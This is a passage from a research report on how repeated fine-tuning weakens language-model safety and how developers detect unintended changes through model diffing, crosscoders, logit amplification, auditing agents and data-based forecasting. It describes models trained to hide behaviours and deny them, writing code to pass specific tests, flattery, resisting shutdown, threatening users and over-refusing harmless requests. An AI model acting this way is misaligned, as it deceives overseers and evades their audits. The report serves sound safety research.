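|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | +24.6 | +1.7, +11.7 | −2.5, −14.2 |
| German summaries | +22.9 | 0.0, +11.7 | −0.8, +5.8 |
| Science questions | +4.6 | +4.2, +10.1 | +12.9, +21.7 |

The code examples did the most damage of any dataset when used first, but reversed some of the damage when used last. The science questions were almost harmless when used first but raised the rate by up to 21.7 points when used last. Testing a dataset on the original model is therefore little help in predicting its effect three rounds later.

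The three effects in the first column sum to 52.1 points. If they had added up, Llama would have reached an attack success rate of 57.9% in every order. It finished between 19.6% and 52.1%, with an average of 33.5%, so the combined increase was on average about half the sum of the separate effects. Mistral started at 52.1% and rose to an average of 68.7%, an increase less than half as large as addition would predict.

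With 240 requests, Llama's fall of 2.5 points could be chance, but its fall of 14.2 points is more than three standard errors. Mistral showed a similar reversal in one training order, where its rate rose to 72.9% after two tasks and then fell to 57.9% after training on code. None of the twelve sequences brought either model back to its starting rate.

The last task mattered most. Both models finished with the highest compliance rates when science questions came last and the lowest when code came last. The ranking held when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with a different random seed. Perhaps each kind of data moves the model towards a particular level of compliance, regardless of where it started. That would explain both the damage and the repair, but they did not test this explanation.

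The loss can occur without varied tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them one after another. The success rate of attacks on Llama rose by 22.9 points, about as much as after a single stage with the same number of code examples. For Mistral, it rose by 17.5 points, compared with 7.1 after the single stage. These are single runs, so it is too early to say that dividing the same amount of training into more rounds makes the damage worse.

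### Repair, and what it costs

A developer can also try to repair the damage on purpose. For the Llama and Mistral models, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 500 examples (350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers) and mixed them into the training data for every task. They used the examples for replay, which trains the model on the stored answers, and for distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions on the same examples.

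The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmless requests come from a test of questions that only sound dangerous.

| Method | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
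| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay more than undid the damage. It made Mistral much safer than the original model on harmful requests, but also made it refuse five times as many harmless ones. Llama already refused most of the harmless requests in this test, so its refusal rate had little room to rise. On an easier set of harmless requests, replay raised Llama's refusal rate from 4.8% to 24.9%.

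Distillation kept both models near their starting points. It compares the model with the original at every step, so small changes cannot build up unnoticed, as they can when the reference model is updated. But it also preserves the original model's faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models more compliant with requests of every kind. Llama's refusals of harmless requests fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which a developer who tested only those requests would have seen as an improvement. Task scores wouldn't have shown the difference either, since Mistral's code score was between 53 and 54 with every method.

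The side effects of repair also depended on the mix of stored examples. Raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% lowered Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests by 11 to 15 percentage points, but raised its attack success rate by 1 to 6 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this with both methods combined and in only two orders.

### When the damage levels off

The loss of safety from repeating the same kind of training may level off. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, first trained a model on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then continued training it on between 1,000 and 10,000 harmless examples and had another model score its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The score changed little with the smallest amounts of data, rose fastest in the middle of the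 range, and then flattened.

The experiment varied the length of a single training stage, and all the extra examples came from the same collection. The result suggests that doubling an already large dataset need not double the damage. It doesn't show that a new kind of data would be harmless at that point, or that the score would stay flat beyond 10,000 examples.

Their experiments also show that a test after one stage of training can be a poor predictor of the result after the next. They trained several chat models on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. After the safety training, Mistral gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the test requests and Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter chat model, to 7.6%. After the harmless instructions, the rates were 75.4% for Mistral and 48.5% for Vicuna, so a developer who had chosen Mistral for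 its better safety score would have ended up with the less safe model.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues attribute some of this fragility to stock refusals. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests begin with the same few words. In one experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. The researchers argue that later training easily overwrites such a narrow pattern and propose teaching the model to explain why each request is harmful.

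In a test on Llama-3-8B, the effect of training on explanations lasted longer than that of training on stock refusals. At first, the model trained on explanations refused 67.7% of harmful requests, compared with 60.6% for the one trained on stock refusals. After both were trained on school mathematics, the rates fell to 34.2% and 16.2%. The model trained on explanations lost about half of its refusals, but its lead grew from 7 points to 18, so the first test had understated the advantage of explanations.

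### A behaviour that a later round brings out

In all these cases, the harm was visible once the round that caused it had ended. In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, a behaviour showed no visible trace after one stage of training, but a harmless later stage brought it out. They call this kind of link between two behaviours a behavioural coupling. The rubber duck that discouraged friendships was one example, but their simplest case involves owls and trees.

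The procedure was the same as for the rubber duck, but the documents described a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees. After the first stage, the model never named the acacia when asked about its favourite tree. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, and the largest drop was 2.2 percentage points.

In the second stage, they trained adapters on 1,000 questions and answers in which the model's favourite animal was the owl. None of these examples was about trees, but the model also began to name the acacia as its favourite tree. Across all three characters and both models, the second stage raised the rate of the hidden behaviour from 0% to between 23% and 93%.

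The second stage had to match the character. After the first stage, training Qwen3.5-9B to prefer cats produced no acacias, and training it to prefer eagles produced them in 9% of answers. Across all three characters, mismatched second stages brought out the hidden behaviour at most 10% of the time. A developer could therefore run several harmless rounds of training, see nothing unusual, and then trigger the behaviour with another round that looked just as harmless.

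Couplings can also form chains, as the rubber duck's whisky recommendations showed. For the owl character, Hahm and colleagues added documents that linked a love of acacias with a love of Gumi, a city in South Korea, without mentioning owls. Another model checked all the documents and found none that connected owls with Gumi. After training only on owls, Qwen still named Gumi as its favourite city in every answer. Searching the data for documents that mention both behaviours would therefore not have revealed the risk.

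The direction of training can also matter. Training Qwen to prefer acacias brought out the preference for owls in every answer. But training it to discourage friendships never brought out the rubber-duck style, perhaps because the training answers used a different style.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately made these links strong. The documents made up half of the text in the first stage, and the instructions for writing them presented each pair of traits as an established fact. The instructions for the owl documents specified that anyone who preferred another animal also preferred another tree, which may explain some of the contrast with cats and eagles. Links in ordinary pretraining data are probably weaker and mixed with contrary examples, and the researchers leave open whether similar effects arise at pretraining scale.

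### What a test between rounds can miss

A larger sample between the two stages wouldn't help, because the model does not yet show the behaviour. Comparing the model with a fixed earlier version works for steady losses, but it wouldn't help either, because both versions would score zero.

The most direct test is to run the planned next round on a copy of the model and examine the result. This takes extra compute and shows only the effect of that round. A different dataset could bring out different side effects.

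Prompting is an alternative that takes less compute. After the first stage, Hahm and colleagues instructed the model to show only the first behaviour, for instance by telling it that it loved owls. The second behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers when averaged over three prompts for each character, but the rate for single prompts ranged from 21% to 73%. Before a training round, a developer could similarly instruct the model to behave as that round will train it to, then run the whole evaluation suite.

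Even then, the suite has to include a test for the behaviour that emerges. Someone who tells a model to love owls has no particular reason to ask it about trees. With 100 behaviours, there are 9,900 ways to choose one to train and another to test, since each pair has to be tested in both directions in case a coupling works in only one.

A developer who knows about a coupling may be able to block it. Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen before the second stage to make the unwanted behaviour less likely, and the behaviour then appeared in none of the answers for any of the three characters. They had to know which behaviour to suppress, so they present this as proof that suppression is possible, not as a general defence.

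### How much applies to commercial models?

These experiments come closest to what a company does when it adapts an open model to one task after another. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest had 20 billion. The researchers mostly trained adapters, in two to five stages. Larger models could be either more stable or less stable, although training on insecure code, at least, affected the larger open models more.

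Large developers also include safety training in their rounds, so the results for ordinary fine-tuning overstate how much their models' refusal rates would fall. The runs with safety examples are a better comparison, and their results ranged from steady losses to overcorrection. But developers add this training because they already know refusals can weaken. Side effects that nobody measures get no such correction, so the runs without safety examples may be the better guide to those. This is a guess, because the sequential experiments test little besides refusal.

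Even if a developer restarts each version from a pretrained model, damage to the weights can still build up over the stages of a single round of training. Habits from earlier versions can also return through reused data and rewards, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did.

Public records of commercial models also include reversals. For example, Llama 2's rhyming recovered, deception partly returned in Claude Fable 5, and resistance to prompt injection improved in Opus 5. Only Llama 2's developers have shown which change caused the reversal.

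With so few versions, it is hard to tell a trend from chance. If a behaviour is equally likely to get better or worse with each release, three changes in a row will go in the same direction one time in four. People also tend to write about the behaviours that changed most, which makes steady trends look more common than they are. A developer with ten or more versions could check for a trend by running the same tests on all of them, including tests of behaviours that nobody has complained about.

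## How can changes that nobody tested for be found?

A developer with two versions of a model can compare them first and then decide which behaviours to test. This is called model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. A two-sample test such as model equality testing can show that two models differ, and model diffing is used to find out how. The developer has to search for candidate differences and then run a separate test of each one, because anyone who reads forty responses will notice some pattern, and many such patterns are due to chance.

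### Proposing a difference, then testing it

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that does both using only the models' responses. It has five steps:

1. The pipeline sorts a large collection of prompts into groups on similar subjects.
2. Both models answer the same prompts.
3. For each group, a language model (GPT-5) reads about 20 responses from each model and describes how they differ in at most 100 words.
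4. A cheaper language model, the grader, receives this description and a response to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see. Without knowing which model wrote the response, it scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the first model. It does this for 80 to 400 responses, half from each model.
5. A statistical test checks whether the first model's responses tend to score higher, and GPT-5 summarises the descriptions that pass.

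Each description gets an AUC, the chance that a random response from the first model scores higher than a random response from the second. A useless description gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

One collection of prompts had 135 groups, each with its own description and test. If the two models were identical and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about seven descriptions would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of accepted findings that are false, known as the false discovery rate.

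The procedure starts from each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the description were useless. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with (i/M) × q, where M is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share of false findings. It then accepts every description up to the last one that is within its limit. Here is an invented example with five tests and q = 0.05:

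| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

Without a correction, the fourth description would also pass. A stricter method, which divides the 5% equally among the five tests, would accept only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts more findings, including a few false ones, which suits a search whose results people will check anyway.

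A description that passes helps the grader tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong. If the description of the new model is "brief, formal and deceptive", the grader may tell the models apart by brevity alone. The developer would have to test separately whether the new model is deceptive.

### What the pipeline found

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could find a known difference by instructing a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a person with a particular trait, such as narcissism or an interest in music. They tried 36 traits, four times each, and always searched with prompts about the other 35. Every run produced at least one description that named the assigned trait, and on average 65% of the prompt groups did. The figure was 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was less likely to adopt that trait when instructed.

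An instruction of this kind affects nearly every answer, so the test was easy. The average AUC was 0.94. It was between 0.58 and 0.74 in the three cases where someone had changed a model's weights. The table shows how many descriptions passed in those cases, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Prompts about traits and values | Questions that invite misconceptions | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia |
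|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 13 of 15 | 25 of 50 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 13 of 15 | 37 of 50 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 0.7 of 15 | 10 of 50 |

The first model, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to reason step by step, as intended, but it had also become more likely to reject harmful ideas and accept human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that the second change came from DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had trained it with human feedback.

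The researchers overwrote ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, one of which placed a man's death in Tirana, Albania. Afterwards the model often described entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. It also answered ordinary statements in the style of a psychological questionnaire and defended dominance and deception more often. On a conventional test, which measures how likely the model is to answer "yes" to statements about its traits, its scores changed by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Editing the weights directly is not fine-tuning in the usual sense, but the results show that such a test can reveal little about what a model writes at length.

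The model that had unlearned Harry Potter more often left sentences blank or completed them vaguely or wrongly. This effect was mild and appeared almost entirely in the Wikipedia sentences, so a developer who had used only the prompts about traits would have missed it.

The number of accepted descriptions also depends on the grader. When Pope and colleagues replaced their usual grader with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the average for the edited model fell from 29 to 14. With GPT-5-nano it was 17. The three changes ranked in the same order of size with all three graders, but the number of findings doesn't measure how many side effects a model has.

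The language models that propose and grade descriptions cost only about $0.09 per description, or $18 for all 200 groups, but the pipeline is not suited to finding rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in a share ε of the new model's responses and never in the old model's, and the grader spots every case but scores all other responses at random. The AUC is then 0.5 + ε/2. The weakest descriptions that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a fault in 14% of responses, so the pipeline would almost certainly have missed GPT-5.1's mentions of goblins.

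### Features that only one model has

Other methods compare the two models' internal activity. A crosscoder is a two-model version of the sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder learns one list of features from which it can reconstruct each model's activity.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared even when only one model has them. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the crosscoder's list of features into three parts, one for shared features and one for each model's own features, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). Anthropic's summary of this work, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), compares the result to a bilingual dictionary with extra sections for words that exist in only one language. The method also works on models with different architectures,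 which a developer needs when a new version is not a modified copy of the old one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared open models from different companies. They found that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a feature, absent from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

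A feature's label is only a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the output. When the researchers suppressed the party feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The evidence is weaker for the American feature. Strengthening that feature made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may contribute little to Llama's ordinary output.

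The party feature turned up in all five repetitions and the American one in four. But a single comparison can produce thousands of features that only one model appears to have, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction of them to matter for safety. Reviewing 3,000 features at five minutes each would take 250 hours. Knowing where to look also helps. The researchers compared a Chinese model with an American one because earlier work had found political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

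Anthropic suggests that such a tool could have flagged the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release. Nobody has tested this, and the tool might have missed the change. The previous version could flatter too, so both models probably had the feature for flattery, and it only became more active. A search limited to new features would miss it. OpenAI's later work on misalignment avoided this problem by ranking GPT-4o's features by how much more active they had become.

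Fine-tuning changes a model much less than two companies' models differ from each other. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, and introduces one trained to prioritize differences between the two models being compared. On ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the new crosscoder found features that caused the trained behaviour. It outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched simpler methods that use no feature dictionary.

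Even a feature that looks new may not come from fine-tuning, because the dictionary may have changed when the researchers trained it on new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes updating the dictionary in stages. Each stage changes only the text or only the model, so researchers can see which change made a feature appear.

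### Does a look inside help?

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a feature-based method with a much simpler one. Both started from two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat. In the simple method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group. In the feature-based method, a third model with a sparse autoencoder read all the responses, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often for one model's text than for the other's.

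They measured the frequency and accuracy of each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge model rated one response as showing more of the behaviour than the other. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the response showing more of it came from the predicted model. The two methods scored about equally well on both measures.

The simple and feature-based methods tended to describe the same change in different terms. Between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. The simple method reported more use of tables to organise information, while the feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Only the simple method detected that the answers of a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice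 had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Both methods found that this model gave harmful advice. That difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new prompts, but the prediction was right every time.

This result is a good reason to start with the method that needs fewer resources, but it does not settle whether examining a model's internal activity helps. The feature-based method examined the internal activity of a third model as it processed the responses, not that of the two models being compared, so it could find only what was already in the text.

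In one test, the researchers compared Google's Gemma 2 9B with a copy trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption, because few WildChat prompts gave it a chance to show and it never appeared in these responses. Both methods did report real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

A developer also cannot look up which of the internal methods works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the researchers behind one method measured how often it catches prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour, while those behind another had a language model grade descriptions of what a model was trained to do, so the two methods' scores cannot be compared.

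### Amplifying the change

A developer with access to both models' token probabilities can also exaggerate the effect of training until rare behaviour becomes common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed this in 2025. A model computes a number for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Amplification replaces each logit with

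amplified = after + α × (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the logits before and after training, and α sets how far to exaggerate. The program draws a token from the amplified probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Suppose the next word in a piece of marriage advice can only be "talk" or "leave". The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so we can fix the logit of "talk" at zero.

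| Model | Logit of "leave" | Probability of "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| After training | −4.6 | 1% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | −4.6 + 2.3 = −2.3 | 9% |
| Amplified, α = 2 | −4.6 + 4.6 = 0 | 50% |

Training made the word ten times as likely. Each further unit of α multiplies its odds by ten again, so someone who reads a few amplified responses will see the word.

Goodfire fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked what to do about an annoying husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. Goodfire also used amplification to anticipate changes later in a reinforcement learning run. After 5% of the run, a small Olmo model refused a certain request in all of 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the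 run, the model complied once in 100 without amplification.

The tests used small models and only a few prompts, and the judge applied a broad definition of harm. One flagged answer was advice that the user try talking to her husband about her feelings. Still, the second test suggests that a developer could find some side effects early enough to change the training run.

Amplification can also produce behaviour that no user would see. Suppose training raises the probability of a word from one in a billion to one in a million. Its logit rises by 6.9, from −20.7 to −13.8, so with α = 2 the amplified logit is again zero. The amplified model produces this word half the time, as in the table, although the real model would produce it 10,000 times less often than "leave". Each amplified word also becomes part of the input to both models, so they can end up continuing a conversation that neither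 would have started.

Goodfire therefore presents the method as a way to detect a behaviour, not to measure how common it is. To learn the behaviour's rate, the developer still has to sample the real model or use importance sampling. The amount of exaggeration also isn't comparable between updates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the same α shifts the logits by a different amount for each fine-tuned model. Goodfire used α values from 0.3 to 20.

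According to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), researchers introduced the formula in 2021 to control toxic language, and others have since rediscovered it several times. That paper uses it to recover facts that someone has trained into a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) works without generating text. It looks for the tokens whose logits have changed most, even on text unrelated to the training, and groups them into clusters that give clues about what the model has learned.

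### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits every method that compares responses. Google DeepMind tried to loosen this limit with "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts, send them to the two models being compared, read up to five responses from each and decide what to try next. Each agent has ten turns and is instructed to assume that the models are identical, to try to refute any pattern it finds, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak.

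The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models, each time with a different starting prompt. Most runs reported a difference, and another model picked the three most interesting for each pair. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne", whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make a weapon, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. The two Pro models also preferred different algorithms for computing Fibonacci numbers. If these were the most interesting of nearly 50 findings per pair, the rest were presumably of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model.

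The agent rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model. It was good at finding what had changed, but worse at finding under what conditions the change appeared. In one test, the changed model switched between two and four spaces of indentation in Python code, but only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but not that it depended on mentioning an animal. Another agent that could see only the changed model missed both, and reported that the model called nearly every cat and dog "Barnaby". Across a set of such subtle changes, comparing two models almost always worked better than examining one.

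The agent also examined the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Like Kempf and colleagues' methods, it missed this assumption. It found instead that the model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI when it gave safety advice. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model's many other side effects. But a developer's real updates also change many things at once, so a search that stops at the first solid difference will tend to stop at a conspicuous one.

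Each prompt in these experiments also started a new conversation, because the models being compared kept no history. An agent that tests models this way would not have found the malformed file edits in Opus 4.8, which Ronacher could reproduce only by continuing a long session.

### A fault in the test models themselves

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a side effect they had caused. They had trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. They wanted to measure how well an investigating agent could uncover such behaviour in a single model using different tools.

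With ordinary conversation and ten guesses, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read internal activity helped the agent with some models and made it worse with others. In one case, the features clearly pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions and never discovered that the model was writing code to pass specific tests. The agent needed to come up with the right explanation as well as have the evidence for it.

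To check their work, Sheshadri and colleagues then had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of these investigations and look for strange behavior they had not planned. In about 20% of the transcripts, the target did not stop at the end of its answer and went on to write the user's next message. All but 5 of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models trained with KTO, a method that learns from separate examples of good and bad responses. In the KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of a good response.

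The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses with invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. They used model diffing only after this, on three of the retrained models. It showed no invented user messages, but it did show some invented facts, digressions and a stray sexual term.

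The researchers discovered the fault by asking an open question about existing transcripts, and comparing training methods then pointed to the cause. The fault was also frequent and easy to recognise. The same search found other oddities, but when the researchers tried to reproduce them, they appeared in less than 1% of responses, too few to tell whether they were side effects or chance.

### From a list of differences to a decision

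A developer who runs these methods will get a long list of differences, most of them real but unimportant. Sorting the list by how many responses each difference affects does not help much, since a new habit of using tables can affect more responses than a new tendency to deceive. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each finding was. Such ratings save time, but they bring back the problem that diffing was supposed to avoid, because a model that classes flattery as politeness will rate it near the bottom of the list.

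Raters from different companies can share such a blind spot, and they can only judge the differences that the search has proposed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot show how many true differences a method has missed. The best available substitute is to plant behaviours in a model and check whether the method finds them. Results of such tests range from complete success with the 36 personas to complete failure with the model that assumed its user was a woman.

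There is little published evidence that any developer has stopped or changed a release because of model diffing. When Anthropic described its tool in March 2026, nobody had applied it to a frontier model. Google DeepMind calls its agents a proof of concept and recommends using them next on a real problem. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward by comparing outputs with and without them, but only after users and staff had noticed the habit. Kempf and colleagues consider the methods they tested useful as an extra check before release, but not yet reliable enough to be a safety audit on their own.

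## Can side effects be predicted from the training data?

A developer who can predict a side effect from the training data can write a test for it before the run starts, measure the current version for comparison, and repeat the test on every checkpoint. If OpenAI had predicted that rewarding thumbs-up ratings would increase flattery, it would have had a reason to test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy. The developer could also change the data or leave some of it out. Forecasts can be useful even if many are wrong, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, while a missed side effect may reach users.

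### Thousands of examples to practise on

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, such as the insecure code and the old bird names. Ye and colleagues, at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used automated search to build their 6,575 new ones. They define such a dataset as one that causes a behaviour the model did not show before, reads like ordinary post-training data, and gives a human reader no reason to expect the effect. Language models score each dataset on these three properties.

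Elicitation is measured by fine-tuning a model on the dataset, giving it 75 to 96 prompts, and having Claude Opus 4.8 score each response from 0 (behaviour absent) to 1 (clearly present). The average score must exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning. For naturalness, another model compares datasets in pairs and picks the one that looks more like real training data, and these choices give each dataset a chess-style rating. Surprisingness is high when frontier models read the dataset and fail to predict its effect.

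These goals conflict, because adding examples of the behaviour strengthens the effect but makes it easier to notice. A search can also exploit the mistakes of the model that scores it, as happens with reward models. Ye and colleagues therefore worked in two stages. In the first, four search methods proposed datasets of about 150 examples, and a cheaper model judged them. One method kept written descriptions of the best datasets, changed them slightly and tried again. In the second stage, stronger models not used in the search rescored the candidates, and 6,575 of 9,119 passed.

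The eight target behaviours were encouraging self-harm, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, talking as if from the 19th century, becoming distressed when criticised, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. Many of the datasets look like everyday advice. One opens with casual tips on making quick dinners and explaining addition to a child. A small model's score for normalising drunk driving rose from 0.10 to 0.22 after the model was trained on this dataset. Some of the cooking answers are very reassuring, so perhaps the model learned to reassure people about anything.

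Many of the effects are small. One dataset counts as teaching the model to threaten users because 3 of 96 responses showed some sign of it. Some effects may not be specific to the dataset, since Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary post-training data could also push some behaviours over their threshold. For an extended collection, they included a dataset only if its effect was clearly larger than that of training on random samples of ordinary data. When they retrained the model on 540 datasets from that collection, only 66% passed again. When datasets are picked by a noisy score, some are picked because they scored well by luck, and the same happens with checkpoints.

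Most of the effects also appear in other models. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also raised the target behaviour in all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect the frontier models had predicted and 53% for those whose effect none of them had predicted correctly. Effects that are harder to predict from the data therefore also depend more on which model the developer trains.

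### What readers of the data predicted

Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read datasets from the collection and predict which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers on 64 datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol made predictions for the same datasets.

The study was meant to have one right answer per dataset. But every dataset turned out to cause at least one other behaviour, so Ye and colleagues counted those behaviours as correct answers too. The table shows both ways of scoring.

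| Predictor | Named the target behaviour | Named any behaviour the dataset caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

Guessing scores 50% because about half of the eight options were correct for the average dataset. Resisting shutdown was correct more often, since 43 of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to do it. Someone who chose that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also relied on this answer, choosing it in 64 of the 82 trials where it missed the target, and 44 of those choices counted as correct. The middle column is therefore a better measure of how well someone can predict a particular risk from the data. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the researchers there, although larger models were not always more accurate than smaller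 ones.

Even the middle column overstates how well the predictors would do in practice, because they had a list of behaviours and knew that each dataset caused one of them. A developer with a new dataset has no such list, and a dataset about helping users with dinner does not suggest a test about drunk driving. In an open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset in the collection and listed up to four behaviours it might cause. Its best guess fully matched the target behaviour for 19% of the datasets, partly for 37%, weakly for 25%, and not at all for 19%. A developer could turn a full match into a test straight away, but a partial match might lead to a test that misses the problem.

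### Whether anything will change at all

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to the one a developer would ask: will training this model on this dataset noticeably increase this kind of misbehaviour? They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 failures, such as deception and sycophancy, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model.

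Frontier models performed close to chance when asked directly to predict side effects. On a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast their own changes did worse than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had done much better in Ye and colleagues' study, where the task took it as given that an effect existed and the model only had to identify which one. The datasets and measures also differed, but prediction seems much easier when it is already given that something will change.

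Chen, Lee and colleagues got better results by splitting the problem into steps. One language model searches the dataset for bad patterns and writes a short report. Another reads the report and rates how strongly the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: the rating for a given failure, the highest rating for any failure, how often the given failure increased in earlier experiments, and how often the model already shows it. On new datasets and stronger models than those used to fit the regression, this forecaster was right 69.7% of the time.

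About 22% of the cases in the original test set were real increases. If the forecaster catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, about four in ten of its warnings will be right. That is accurate enough to help decide which tests to write, but not to justify discarding data. When Chen, Lee and colleagues removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations found little benefit.

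The regression relies almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure, so it is better at recognising a generally bad dataset than at predicting which failure the dataset will cause. The researchers had also added bad examples to most of the datasets, so the results are weaker evidence about data in which every example is acceptable.

### Estimating the effect without training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip the reader and let the model's own internal activity stand in for training. They run the untrained model on the examples in a dataset and record its activity at the last token of each one. This activity is a long list of numbers at every layer of the network, and averaging the lists gives a summary h of the dataset. The researchers then ask the same untrained model test questions while adding the summary to its activity a:

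new activity = a + α × h

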